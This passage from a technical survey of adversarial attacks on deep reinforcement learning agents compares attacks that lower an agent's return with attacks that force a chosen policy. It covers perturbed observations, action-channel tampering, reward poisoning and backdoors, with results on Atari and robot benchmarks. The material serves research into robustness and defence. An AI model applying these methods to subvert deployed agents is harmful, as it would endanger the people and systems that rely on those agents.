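It's harder if π† involves chance. Suppose the shop owner wants the courier to pass the shop on exactly half its trips, to avoid suspicion. If the attacker's reward is higher for the shop road than for the direct road, the best policy is to pass the shop every time, and if it is lower, the best policy is never to pass. If the two rewards are equal, every mixture is equally good. No fixed reward makes half and half the only best policy, and neither does the average score E[U(τ) | ν] used earlier to define the attacker's problem in general.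 For a target policy like this one, J(ν) has to depend on the whole distribution of trajectories.

Yamabe and colleagues get around this with a discriminator, a function trained to distinguish the attacked victim's steps from those of the target policy. The attacker earns reward for steps that the discriminator doesn't classify as the victim's. If the attacked courier passes the shop more often than the target policy would, the discriminator starts to associate shop trips with the victim, and the reward for them falls. They prove that, for a broad class of divergences, minimising D(π∘ν, π†) is equivalent to maximising a reward built from the best discriminator. Their algorithm trains the discriminator alongside the attack, so the reward changes as the attack improves.

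### Why negating the victim's reward isn't enough

Both intents amount to maximising some reward, but an attacker who wants to force a particular policy can't always get that reward by negating the victim's. Negation reverses the victim's ranking, so the maximum is always the victim's worst option. For the courier, the negated rewards are −10 for the direct road, −9 for the shop road and 0 for the ditch. Maximising them leads to the ditch, so an attacker who wants the courier to take the shop road needs a different reward.

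Other functions of the return don't solve the problem. The attacker could aim for a return of exactly 9, but if a river road also earns 9, the courier might take that road and never pass the shop.

The same problem comes up in less artificial tasks. Yamabe and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to do one of two opposite jobs, such as closing a window, and then tried to make them do the other. They point out that the reward for opening a window isn't the negative of the reward for closing it. An arm could presumably score badly at closing just by staying away from the window.

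The attacker's interests can also partly overlap with the victim's loss. In *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (2025), one attacker gets 20 when the victim reaches a yellow flag, 10 when it falls into a trap and −2 when it reaches a red flag. The victim loses 10 when it falls into a trap. With the trigger active, the victim's value fell to −1.40 and the attacker's was 4.73. The paper explains that the reward for the yellow flag draws the victim towards nearby traps, making it more likely to fall into one. Some of the lost return is therefore a side effect of steering the victim towards the yellow flag.

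This suggests a way to tell the two intents apart when the outcome is the same. Suppose an attacker steers the courier into the ditch, either to make it fail or because friends are waiting there to take the parcel. If the developers changed the reward function so that reaching the ditch earned a reward of 12, an attacker who wanted low returns would start steering the courier somewhere else, while one who wanted the parcel would still steer it into the ditch.

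### Intent and timing

Performance degradation means a lower return at test time, which is easy to misread as a claim about when the attack happens. It only fixes when someone measures the harm. An attacker can cause that harm months earlier, by corrupting the victim's training, and can pursue coercion at either time too:

| Intent | Attack while the victim is learning | Attack after its policy is fixed |
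|---|---|---|
| Performance degradation | An adversary interferes with training so that the agent learns nothing meaningful (a scenario from an earlier technical report, cited by Huang and colleagues) | An adversary lowers the success rate of a deployed victim (*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*) |
| Coercion | The attacker alters rewards until π† is optimal wherever the learner can go (*When Can You Poison Rewards?*) | False frames make a Pong agent aim for the centre (*Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*) |

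Some methods can be used for either goal. Yamabe and colleagues mention a poisoning method called VA2C-P that can either degrade the victim's performance or align the victim with a target policy, and Wu and colleagues describe a reward-poisoning framework with two similar modes.

*Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022) defines test-time attacks by timing alone, as attacks on "a fully trained, static policy". *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) ties timing to intent, describing training-time attacks as making the agent learn a target policy and test-time attacks as degrading its performance. That description fits many papers, but as a definition it would exclude training-time attacks that degrade performance and test-time attacks that force a target policy.

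Coercion can also count before deployment. Rakhsha and colleagues measure the average mismatch between a learner's actions and the target policy π† while it is still learning. An attacker who wants the courier to pass the shop today may not care what policy the courier ends up learning.

Two kinds of attack are hard to place in the grid. A backdoor belongs in both columns, because the attacker plants it during training and triggers it after deployment. The other is reward poisoning at test time. A deployed agent with fixed parameters usually doesn't use rewards, but *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) studies an exception. The victim is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and it chooses actions based on a record of its recent states, actions and rewards. False rewards in that record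 change its behaviour even though its parameters stay fixed. The attacker minimises the *true* return and doesn't force any particular policy, so this attack degrades performance through rewards, which normally matter only in training.

### Aims in between

Lin and colleagues (2017) proposed an "enchanting attack", which lures the victim to a chosen state by any route. Yamabe and colleagues treat this as a separate category, alongside reward minimisation and behaviour-targeted attacks. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* treats it as a special case of imposing a reward, since the attacker can reward the victim for reaching that state.

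These attacks differ in how many policies would satisfy the attacker. If the shop owner only wants the courier at the shop door by noon, any policy that gets it there will do, but very few will if the owner also cares about the route and the speed. Luring is a loose form of coercion, in which the attacker chooses a set of acceptable policies and doesn't mind which one the victim follows. An attacker who wants to degrade performance also accepts any policy in a set, but the victim's reward function determines which policies belong to it. *RAT* trains a target policy from people's preferences between pairs of short behaviour clips, so the attacker never has to write π† down in advance.

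### What "targeted" means

The word "targeted" comes from research on image classifiers, where a targeted attack produces one particular wrong label and an untargeted attack produces any wrong label. It has since gained several meanings. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) uses it for attacks that make an agent follow an outsider's policy.

| Term | Used by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Hussenot and colleagues | Coercion |
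| Targeted | *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* | Luring the victim to a chosen location |
| Targeted | Qiaoben and colleagues | Steering each action towards a chosen one, here to minimise return |
| Targeted agents | Andam and colleagues | The members of a team whose observations the attacker changes |
| Target-specific | *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* | Built to fool one particular model |
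| Behaviour-targeted | Yamabe and colleagues; Sasnauskas and colleagues | Coercion |
| Policy-forcing | Sasnauskas and colleagues | Coercion |
| Reward-minimisation | Yamabe and colleagues | Performance degradation |

Qiaoben and colleagues' use of "targeted" and "untargeted" is probably the most confusing. Every attack they compare aims to lower the victim's return, and they find that steering the victim towards a well-chosen bad policy lowers it more than pushing the victim away from its preferred action. They call the first approach targeted and the second untargeted, so their conclusion that targeted attacks are much stronger can be misread as saying that forcing a policy is easier than degrading performance.

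"Adversarial policy" also has two meanings. Yamabe and colleagues use it for the network that produces false observations. Much of the literature uses it only for a policy that acts in the same environment as the victim, and this report does the same.

Calling an attack "optimal" also requires stating its objective. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) derives optimal attacks from a well-defined attacker's objective. An attack that sends the courier into the ditch every time is optimal for someone who wants low returns but useless to the shop owner.

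## How do attackers lower the return of a trained agent?

Most attacks that degrade a trained agent's performance falsify its observations. The simplest ones treat each frame as a separate problem. In principle, the strongest attack plans a whole episode, but in published comparisons some attacks that plan very little have outperformed ones that plan the whole episode.

### One gradient step per frame

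The fast gradient sign method relies on the way to raise a linear function as much as possible when each coordinate can change by at most ε. For g(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, the attacker adds ε to each coordinate with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each coordinate with a negative weight. This raises g by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). With w = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.05, the best change is (+0.05, −0.05, +0.05), and g rises by 0.225.

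That sum has one term per coordinate, so tiny changes to many coordinates can add up to a large effect. Huang and colleagues attacked game-playing policies whose input was the last four frames, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, or 28,224 numbers in all. If the average |w| were 0.1, changing every number by 0.001 would move g by 2.8.

A neural network isn't linear, but it's often close to linear near a given input, so the attacker uses the gradient of a loss in place of w. With an image classifier, the loss compares the network's output with the correct label. Nobody supplies a correct action for each frame of a game, so Huang and colleagues use the policy's own favourite action, a*, as the label:

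L(o) = −log π(a* | o),  o′ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒL)

Raising L makes a* less likely. This works directly for policies that output action probabilities, but a deep Q-network (DQN) always takes the action with the highest Q-value. A very small change to the frame usually doesn't change that choice, and the gradient is then zero, so it doesn't show the attacker how to alter the frame. Huang and colleagues get around this by converting the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^Q. They use these probabilities only to compute the false frame, and the victim still chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

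"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" (2017) tested the attack on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The researchers trained the victims with DQN and with two algorithms that learn action probabilities, TRPO and A3C. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies, attacked up to three of the best, and averaged the score over ten episodes. In many cases, changing each pixel by no more than 0.001 cut the score by 50% or more. The DQN victims tended to be the most vulnerable.

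Limiting the total change instead of the change per pixel made the attack even stronger. At ε = 0.001, the total is about 28, enough to turn 28 of the input's 28,224 pixel values from black to white. The attacker concentrates the change on the pixels with the steepest gradients.

Huang and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker couldn't see the victim's network and computed the false frames using their own policy. These attacks did less damage, and even less when the attacker's policy was trained with a different algorithm, but they still lowered the score significantly in most games.

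The results probably understate how vulnerable these victims were, because the paper uses the gradient sign method, which was chosen for its speed despite its lower success rate. I would put less weight on the ranking of the three algorithms, since some combinations had only one policy good enough to attack.

### Choosing when to attack

Attacking every frame is wasteful, because in many frames the victim's action hardly matters. It also gives a detector more chances to notice. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore limit how many steps the attacker may use. For an episode of L steps, the attacker chooses a perturbation δₜ for each step and a switch bₜ that is 1 if the attack is on and 0 if it is off:

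minimise the expected return, with o′ₜ = oₜ + bₜδₜ and b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

Here Γ is the largest number of steps the attacker may use. There are 2^L ways to set the switches, and each attacked step changes the observations that follow, so an exact solution is out of reach for a long episode. Lin and colleagues use a rule of thumb instead. They measure how strongly the victim prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

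c(s) = max over a of π(a | s) − min over a of π(a | s)

The attacker acts whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β. For a DQN victim, the attacker first divides each Q-value by a temperature T and applies a softmax to get probabilities.

At the courier's fork, where the Q-values are 10, 9 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.00003, so c is 0.73. On an open stretch where the Q-values are 10, 9.9 and 9.8, c is only 0.07. An attacker with β = 0.5 would attack at the fork but not on the open stretch. Whether c exceeds β also depends on the temperature. With T = 10, c at the fork falls to 0.28, and the same attacker would not attack there.

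When they attack, Lin and colleagues look for a false frame that makes the victim's least preferred action its most preferred. This is more specific than the gradient sign attack, which only pushes the victim away from its most preferred action. In their Pong example, an attack at step 84, when the ball is close to the paddle, changes "up" to "down" and the agent misses. An attack at step 25, when the ball is far away, does not affect the score.

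Across five Atari games, with DQN and A3C victims, the strategically timed attack lowered the score as much as attacking at every step, with only a quarter as many attacks. However, *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* later reported that a DQN victim playing Breakout averaged 356 points without an attack, 34 under the gradient sign attack and 58 under the strategically timed attack. Attacking fewer frames may therefore do less damage, depending on the game and the threshold.

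The timing rule is also less reliable when the victim outputs probabilities directly, because a policy can be almost certain about a choice that makes little difference. If the courier always takes one of two nearly identical lanes, c is close to 1, but forcing it into the other lane would barely lower its return.

### Why attacking each step separately falls short

Even an attacker who knows the exact value of each action can choose badly. Suppose the courier reaches a junction where exit a is a muddy track, exit b runs beside a canal, and exit c is the main road. Exit b is safe if the courier's sensors are accurate, but a false reading there can send it into the water.

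| Exit | Return if the courier then acts freely | Return if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| a, muddy track | 4 | 3 |
| b, canal road | 8 | −10 |
| c, main road | 10 | 5 |

Suppose the victim is a courier whose Q-values for its three available actions are 4, 8 and 10. A short-sighted attacker forces action a because it has the lowest Q-value, and if the attack continues, the courier's return is 3. An attacker who plans ahead forces action b, which has a higher Q-value, and then sends the courier into a canal, for a return of −10.

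The short-sighted attacker's Q-values are correct for a courier that nobody attacks again. The mistake is using them when the attack will continue. Planning ahead can also lead the attacker to choose a over b. If the attacker can send only one false reading, the courier will act freely afterwards, and a is the better choice because it leaves a return of 4 instead of the 8 that b would leave.

The two earlier attacks don't solve this problem. The gradient sign attack pushes the courier away from c, and the shape of the network determines whether it chooses a or b. Lin and colleagues' attack pushes the courier towards its least preferred exit, which is a if its preferences follow the Q-values.

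### Planning as a reinforcement learning problem

An attacker can plan using the state-adversarial Markov decision process of Zhang and colleagues, in which it can show the agent any false observation s̃ from the permitted set B(s) in place of the true state s.

If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment. The attacker then faces an ordinary decision process of its own:

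- Its state is the true state s.
- Its action is the false observation s̃.
- The next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a | s̃) P(s′ | s, a).
- Its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed.

Let V(s) be the lowest return the attacker can force from s onward. It satisfies

V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

This attack differs from the short-sighted one in the last term, where V(s′) is the victim's future return *under continued attack* rather than its usual value.

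To solve the junction with this equation, the attacker works backwards. Take γ = 1 and let all the reward arrive after the junction. The attacker first finds the lowest return it can cause on each road, which gives 3, −10 and 5. It then picks a false observation at the junction that makes the courier take b, the road with the lowest return. If no observation in B(s) does that, the attacker aims for a instead.

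The same framework can handle a limit on the number of attacks. The attacker includes the number of attacks it has left in its state, and the solution determines both when and how to attack. Lin and colleagues approximated this problem with a threshold.

For a fixed victim with finitely many states and observations, standard theory guarantees a best attack that depends only on the attacker's current state. But *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes Zhang and colleagues' finding that an agent under this kind of attack may have no stationary optimal policy, meaning one that uses the same rule at every step.

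Russo and Proutiere had reached a similar formulation in 2019. If the attacker knows the victim's policy, the dynamics and the rewards, it can find the optimal attack by solving a Markov decision process. Otherwise, it can train an attack with reinforcement learning. Russo and Proutiere also connected the possible damage to the smoothness of the victim's policy. An attacker can do less damage when small changes in the policy's observations cause only small changes in its actions.

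### Training the attacker

Solving the equation exactly isn't practical for a robot or a video game, so researchers train a neural network as the attacker, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in the decision process just described. Researchers often call this method SA-RL, after the state-adversarial framework, and associate it with the 2021 paper on learned optimal adversaries. That paper also describes training the attacker and the victim in alternation to make the victim more robust.

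SA-RL is designed to find the optimal adversary, but training may not find it. In Qiaoben and colleagues' comparison on four simulated robots, an adversary trained to minimise return directly did best on only one.

Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the observation. An SA-RL attacker has to choose a value for every number in it. That may be manageable for a robot with a few dozen sensor readings, but the Atari policies take in 28,224 numbers per step.

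Sun and colleagues reduce the search with PA-AD (policy adversarial actor-director), which splits the attacker into two parts. The director uses reinforcement learning to choose the direction in which to push the victim's action probabilities. The actor then searches within the budget for a false observation that has this effect. At the junction, the director would learn to push the victim toward exit b, and the actor would work out which pixels to change. In a game with six actions, the director only has to deal with six probabilities instead of 28,224 pixels, and the actor can use gradients to find the pixel changes.

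### Spending the budget on the right sensors

The attacker can also fix the direction of each change and learn only its size. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, motivate this with a four-wheeled robot that must reach a goal without touching hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all its sensor readings, the robot wobbled but reached the goal. When they concentrated the same budget on the readings for the area in front, the robot ran into hazards and never reached it.

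STAR, an attack published in March 2025, takes the direction for each reading from the sign of the gradient, as the simplest attack does. A trained network then divides the readings into critical and redundant ones. A critical reading moves by βε and a redundant one by (1 − β)ε, where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, critical readings move by 0.075 and redundant ones by 0.025. The network learns this division by reinforcement learning, using the victim's negated reward and an extra term that depends on the randomness of both policies. STAR therefore takes later rewards into account when dividing the readings, but it can't choose freely among false observations.

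The victims were two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, which earned reward for walking forward without using too much force. Each figure below is an average over 20 episodes:

| Attack | Aliengo, reward per step (ε = 0.025) | ANYmal, reward per step (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | 1.141 |
| Random noise | 0.927 | 1.128 |
| Gradient sign, one step | 0.819 | 0.947 |
| Best competing gradient attack | 0.674 | 0.782 |
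| STAR | 0.622 | 0.714 |

Random noise had almost no effect at either budget. STAR cut Aliengo's reward by 33.9% and ANYmal's by 37.4%. The paper reports 45.4% for ANYmal because it divides by Aliengo's unattacked reward instead of ANYmal's. ANYmal also fell about once every 134 control steps, instead of once every 4,000. At 100 steps a second, that is a fall roughly every 1.3 seconds.

The paper compares STAR only with random noise and gradient attacks, so it doesn't show whether STAR does more damage than SA-RL or PA-AD. It tests only one defence, which is to train the victims further on STAR's perturbations. After this training, the victims kept most of their reward under the gradient attacks.

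The theory behind STAR is weaker than the experiments. The paper gives one necessary and one sufficient condition for a successful attack. Both use a quantity δ, which is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability under attack minus its original probability. Each set of probabilities sums to 1, so δ as written is always 0. The necessary condition then holds for every attack, and the sufficient condition holds only when the attack leaves the victim's policy unchanged. STAR may still be a good design, but the evidence for it comes from the robot experiments.

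### Remembering earlier perturbations

SA-RL and PA-AD choose each false observation from the current state. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, argues that this makes successive perturbations too independent to work towards a common goal. Its attack, AAT, uses a transformer to generate each perturbation from the recent history of states, actions and perturbations. By default, the transformer processes this history in three windows, covering the last 5, 10 and 20 steps, and combines the results. The short window is meant to help change the victim's next action, and the longer ones to keep the attack consistent.

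AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks. From these it estimates the advantage of each perturbation, which is how much better the perturbation works than is usual in that situation:

A = Q(s, a, δ) − V(s, a)

Here Q and V measure success from the attacker's side. Their estimates can be far too high for situations that rarely appear in the recordings, so AAT replaces A with A / (1 + λ|A|), which stays below 1/λ. With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, while an implausible 9 becomes 0.9. During an attack, AAT predicts the highest advantage available in the current state and generates a perturbation to match that advantage. This requires a single pass through the network and takes about 2 milliseconds per frame in Breakout.

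The paper tests AAT on undefended victims and on Pong victims with three kinds of defence. Adversarial training shows the victim false observations while it learns. Regularisation based on the state-adversarial framework trains it to act similarly on similar observations. The third defence treats training as a game against an attacker and looks for an equilibrium. These are the average scores for DQN victims:

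| Attack | Breakout, no defence | Pong, adversarial training | Pong, regularisation | Pong, game-based defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 18.0 |
| Gradient sign | 34.3 | 16.1 | 17.4 | 16.6 |
| Strategic timing | 57.7 | 15.1 | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| PA-AD | 46.4 | −4.7 | −1.4 | −6.2 |
| AAT | 6.6 | −10.2 | −8.2 | −9.7 |

On the undefended Breakout victim, the gradient sign attack removes about 90% of the score, and PA-AD removes slightly less despite its planning. The defended Pong victims are a much better test. The gradient sign attack takes at most 2.7 points from each of them, including those trained with three other algorithms, while PA-AD turns most of their wins into losses. Testing only on undefended victims can therefore make a weak attack look nearly as good as a strong one.

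AAT's lead over the other learned attacks is less consistent than the DQN column suggests. Across all four training algorithms and three defences, AAT left the victim with the lowest score in 8 of 12 cases. PA-AD did better in two cases and an attack called AdvRL-GAN in the other two, though some differences were well within the variation between runs. The paper also reports that blurring the frames and rebuilding them with a generative model protected the victim better than adversarial training did, but that AAT still lowered the victim's score.

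The clearest sign of longer-term planning in AAT comes from a football simulator. Gradient attacks often made the player lose the ball, while AAT tended to make the player pass it to an opponent, which gives the other side a chance to score.

AAT can improve on the recorded attacks it learns from, but only if some of them worked. The best set of recordings contained episodes in which a gradient sign attack had already cut the victim's score by more than 80%. When AAT learned from recordings of random perturbations, it barely affected a DQN victim playing Seaquest, which scored 2,326 instead of 2,385. Victims trained with two of the other algorithms scored higher than they did without an attack.

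### Leaving the ε-ball

All of these attacks keep the false observation numerically close to the true one. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2025, argues that this limit protects image-based agents more than researchers had realised. If a car's camera shows a pedestrian, small changes to every pixel add noise but leave the pedestrian in the picture, so a defence that removes the noise can recover the scene.

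The paper's attack, SHIFT, generates a plausible picture of a different scene. It uses a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and removes it in stages to form an image. The attackers train this model on ordinary play to produce a realistic next frame from the preceding four. During the attack, they adjust the image at each stage in two ways. One adjustment lowers Q^π(s, π(s̃)), the value in the true state s of the action the victim would take on seeing the false frame s̃. The other keeps the image realistic by lowering the error of a second network trained to reproduce normal frames.

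SHIFT comes in two versions. SHIFT-O continues from the true history, so it might delete a pedestrian from an otherwise accurate view of a crossing. SHIFT-I continues from the false history the victim has already seen, so it can build up a consistent sequence of observations in which the car has passed the crossing, while the real car has not reached it.

DP-DQN and DMBP, which both use diffusion models to recover the true frame, were the hardest defences to beat. The table shows results for a DP-DQN victim in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. An undefended victim scores 34.1 without an attack.

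| Attack | Score | Frames on which the victim's action changed |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, ε = 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotating the image by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

The damage an attack does evidently depends on which actions the attacker changes as well as how many. PA-AD changed three times as many actions as projected gradient descent did but caused no more damage. Rotating the image changed more actions than SHIFT-O did but left the agent with a higher score.

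The paper also reports tests of SHIFT against SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN, three defences that regularise the policy during training. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, SHIFT-I cut the scores of victims using any of the five defences to −20 or below. According to the paper's summary, SHIFT lowers rewards "by more than 50%" in various environments, but some victims lost less than that. In Freeway, a victim using DMBP scored 22.0 against SHIFT-O and 19.2 against SHIFT-I. It scored 31.0 when SHIFT-O attacked only a quarter of the frames.

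SHIFT's strength doesn't come from long-term planning. The Q-values that guide it assume that the victim will act freely afterwards, so at the courier's junction SHIFT would aim for the muddy track. SHIFT-I sometimes did more damage when it aimed to mislead the victim on a quarter of the frames than on all of them. In Freeway, for example, the DP-DQN victim scored 7.4 at the quarter rate and 10.6 at the full rate, whereas a perfect planner could never do worse with more chances to attack. This evidence is only suggestive, since each score is an average over ten runs. Even at the quarter rate, SHIFT-I supplies invented frames in between to keep what the victim sees consistent.

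To use SHIFT, an attacker must see the true state in real time and know the victim's policy and every defence it uses. Both versions also leave traces that a defender could look for. With SHIFT-O, a pedestrian may vanish between two frames, and this inconsistency with the earlier frames could expose the attack. SHIFT-I avoids that inconsistency, but a single true observation, perhaps from a sensor the attacker doesn't control, would contradict the entire false history it has shown the agent.

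## How can a trained agent be made to follow an attacker's policy?

An attacker who changes only observations can cause only the actions that the victim would take under some permitted false observation. Suppose every false GPS reading within the budget sends the courier either down the direct road or into the ditch. An attacker who wants low returns can then get the lowest possible return, 0. But the shop owner can't get the courier onto the shop road, because no permitted reading produces that action.

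### What false observations can achieve

The attacked policy π∘ν averages the victim's responses to the permitted false observations, B(s). To match a target policy π† exactly, the attacker therefore needs the following to hold in every state s that π† can reach:

π†(· | s) = Σ over ŝ in B(s) of w(ŝ) π(· | ŝ), for some weights w(ŝ) ≥ 0 that add up to 1

States that π† never reaches don't matter, because a victim that matches π† exactly never gets there either.

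Suppose the attacker can show the courier either of two false readings. The first makes the courier take the shop road with probability 0.7 and end up in the ditch with probability 0.3. The second makes it take the shop road with probability 0.2 and the direct road with probability 0.8. By mixing the two, the attacker can set the probability of the shop road anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. If the attacker's policy π† takes the shop road half the time and the direct road otherwise, showing the first reading on 60% of trips gives the right probability for the shop road, 0.5. But it also puts the courier in the ditch on 18% of trips, which π† never does, so the courier's behavior still doesn't match π†.

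Degrading performance has no such condition, because some protocol always gives the lowest return available, even if that return isn't very low. A long task also favours an attacker who only wants the agent to fail, since one mistake may be enough, whereas an attacker forcing a policy needs the agent to take the right action at every step.

A larger budget only adds observations to B(s), the set of permitted observations, so it can't make a feasible target infeasible. Nobody can check every permitted observation for a camera or a robot with dozens of sensors, so researchers mostly learn what is feasible by trying attacks. An attack may fail on a feasible target because the search was poor.

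### Luring the victim to one state

The enchanting attack by Lin and colleagues lures an Atari agent toward a screen image that the attacker wants the game to show after a set number of steps. The attacker first plans a sequence of actions to reach that image, as if they controlled the agent, and then looks for false frames that make the agent take those actions.

To plan, the attacker needs to predict where a sequence of actions leads. Lin and colleagues train a network on recorded video to predict the frame that follows a given sequence of H actions. A planner samples 2,000 action sequences, predicts the final frame for each, and ranks them by the straight-line distance between that frame and the target state s_g. It keeps the best 400, shifts its sampling probabilities towards them and samples again. After five rounds, it picks the sequence whose predicted final frame is closest to s_g.

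The attacker then computes a false frame that makes the victim take the first action in the plan. Lin and colleagues compute it with Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for a small change that makes a network choose a specified output. After each step, the attacker plans again from the new state, so one failure doesn't ruin the attack.

Lin and colleagues report that the attack reached its target more than 70% of the time. It requires white-box access to the victim and a good predictive model of the game. Its planner also doesn't check whether the victim can be made to take the planned actions. If no false frame makes the victim turn left at a certain point, the planner may still choose a route that turns left there, and may do so again when it replans. Pixel distance is also a crude measure of closeness to the target, because a frame with the player's character two squares from its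 target position may score no better than one with the character across the maze.

### One mask for each action

An attacker who wants control throughout an episode has to act quickly, but running a video model and a slow search at every frame takes time. *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) moved most of the computation to before the episode. Its method, later published as CopyCAT, computes one fixed mask for each action, which should make the victim take that action whatever is on the screen.

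For an action a, the mask η is the one that minimises the average of

−log π(a | o + η) + α‖η‖²

The first term is small when the masked frame makes the victim likely to take action a. The second term keeps the mask faint. Hussenot and colleagues average over frames from 25 episodes of the victim's play and 25 of the target policy's. They include both because a victim under successful attack starts to see the frames the target policy would see.

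Atari agents take in several recent frames at once, so earlier masks are still in the victim's input when the attacker adds a new one. The attacker doesn't know in advance which masks those will be. Hussenot and colleagues therefore add random noise to the earlier frames while computing each mask, so that it works regardless of which masks came before.

During the game, the attacker runs π† on the true frame to find the action it selects, then adds the mask for that action. A game with six actions needs six masks.

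The victims were deep Q-networks, and the target policy was Rainbow, the stronger agent from the earlier Space Invaders example. Under attack, the victims took Rainbow's preferred action more than 95% of the time, and their scores rose to about Rainbow's level. The higher scores are a sign that the attack controlled the victims, but the match rate is better evidence, because a victim could also score well by playing differently from Rainbow.

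The masks are visible. One used in Space Invaders changes a pixel by up to 75 grey levels out of 255, although most of the mask is close to zero. Hussenot and colleagues argue that a person could play just as well with the masks on screen, but they didn't test this with players.

They also tried computing a new perturbation for every frame, which allows a direct comparison between forcing a policy and degrading performance. The limit on each perturbation, ε, is measured in grey levels out of 255 and applies to either the largest change to any pixel or the root-mean-square change. An ε of 0.2 was generally enough to reduce a victim's score to that of an agent acting at random. Bringing a deep Q-network close to Rainbow's score took an ε of about 1.5 in Space Invaders and HERO, and 0.5 in Air Raid. Forcing the policy therefore took an ε roughly 2.5 to 7.5 times as large. The ratio is only a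 rough guide, because reaching a random agent's score and matching a strong agent's score are different standards of success.

The gradient also has to be more accurate. A single step of the fast gradient sign method usually made the victim abandon its preferred action, but was too imprecise to make it choose a specific replacement. Hussenot and colleagues therefore needed methods that take several smaller steps.

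In the most extreme test, the victim was an untrained deep Q-network with random weights. The attack could still make it play at Rainbow's level, with ε = 5 in Space Invaders and ε = 10 in HERO. The skill came from the target policy, and the victim's network mostly just converted the perturbed frames into actions. This suggests that feasibility is easy to satisfy when the observation contains thousands of pixels and the agent has only a few actions.

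A robot is harder to control this way. If its actions are continuous, such as motor forces, there are infinitely many, so the attacker can't prepare a mask for each. Yamabe and colleagues also point out that the masks take a lot of computation to prepare when there are many actions.

### Changing the actions themselves

An attacker on the action channel changes the victim's actions directly, so it doesn't need to find an observation that fools the network. If the victim outputs a and the attacker can add any δ within its budget, the attacker can make the robot take any action within that range of a. With a large enough budget, the attacker can make the robot follow any policy the robot can physically carry out.

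*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes an attack in which a second agent adds small changes to the victim's motor commands to bring it to a chosen location. The second agent learns which changes work by observing their effects.

Small changes can add up. A vehicle whose heading is off by two degrees ends up about 3.5 metres to one side after 100 metres. If the attacker leaves the victim's observations unaltered, the victim still sees its true position and may steer back, so the attacker has to overcome those corrections at every step. An attacker who alters the observations can hide the drift, but can only cause actions that the victim's network outputs in response to some altered observation.

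### Learning the target from human preferences

These attacks all assume that the attacker can specify the behaviour it wants as a target image, a policy or a location. Some behaviours are easy to recognise but hard to specify. *RAT* gives the example of making a coin-collecting robot walk into a bomb.

The attack trains three networks together. The first is the target policy, or intention policy, which learns from people's choices between short clips of behaviour. A reward model r̂ learns to predict those choices using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer clip 1 to clip 2 is

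exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over each clip. If the sums are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. When people choose otherwise, training adjusts r̂. The intention policy learns to maximise r̂ by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The second network, the adversary, alters each observation to bring the victim's action probabilities closer to those of the intention policy, minimising the KL divergence between them. Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm that trains the intention policy, rewards some randomness, which helps keep this divergence from becoming infinite.

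The third network sets the weight of each state in the adversary's training. Training alternates between the adversary and these weights. The adversary trains on the weighted states, then the weights change to reduce a separate loss that measures how well the attacked victim performs.

According to the paper, *RAT* induced specific behaviours in simulated robots better than existing attacks. It also worked on Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recorded data and choose actions with a transformer. Yamabe and colleagues object that the attack needs white-box access and usually thousands of preference labels.

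The intention policy also learns without regard to what the victim can be made to do. For example, people may prefer clips of a robot turning sharply left, even if no permitted observation would make the victim turn that way. The adversary can then only bring the victim as close to that turn as the victim's network allows.

### The Behavior Imitation Attack

In Yamabe and colleagues' Behavior Imitation Attack (BIA), the attacker records a few demonstrations of the desired behaviour and trains an adversary to make the victim imitate them. The attack is designed to work without access to the victim's network or a description of the behaviour.

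Ordinary imitation learning compares a policy's behaviour with demonstrations and adjusts the policy's weights to reduce the difference. Here the imitating policy, π∘ν, combines the attacker's network with the victim's. The attacker can't change the victim's weights and, without white-box access, can't pass a gradient through them. Yamabe and colleagues avoid this problem by turning imitation into a reward-maximisation problem.

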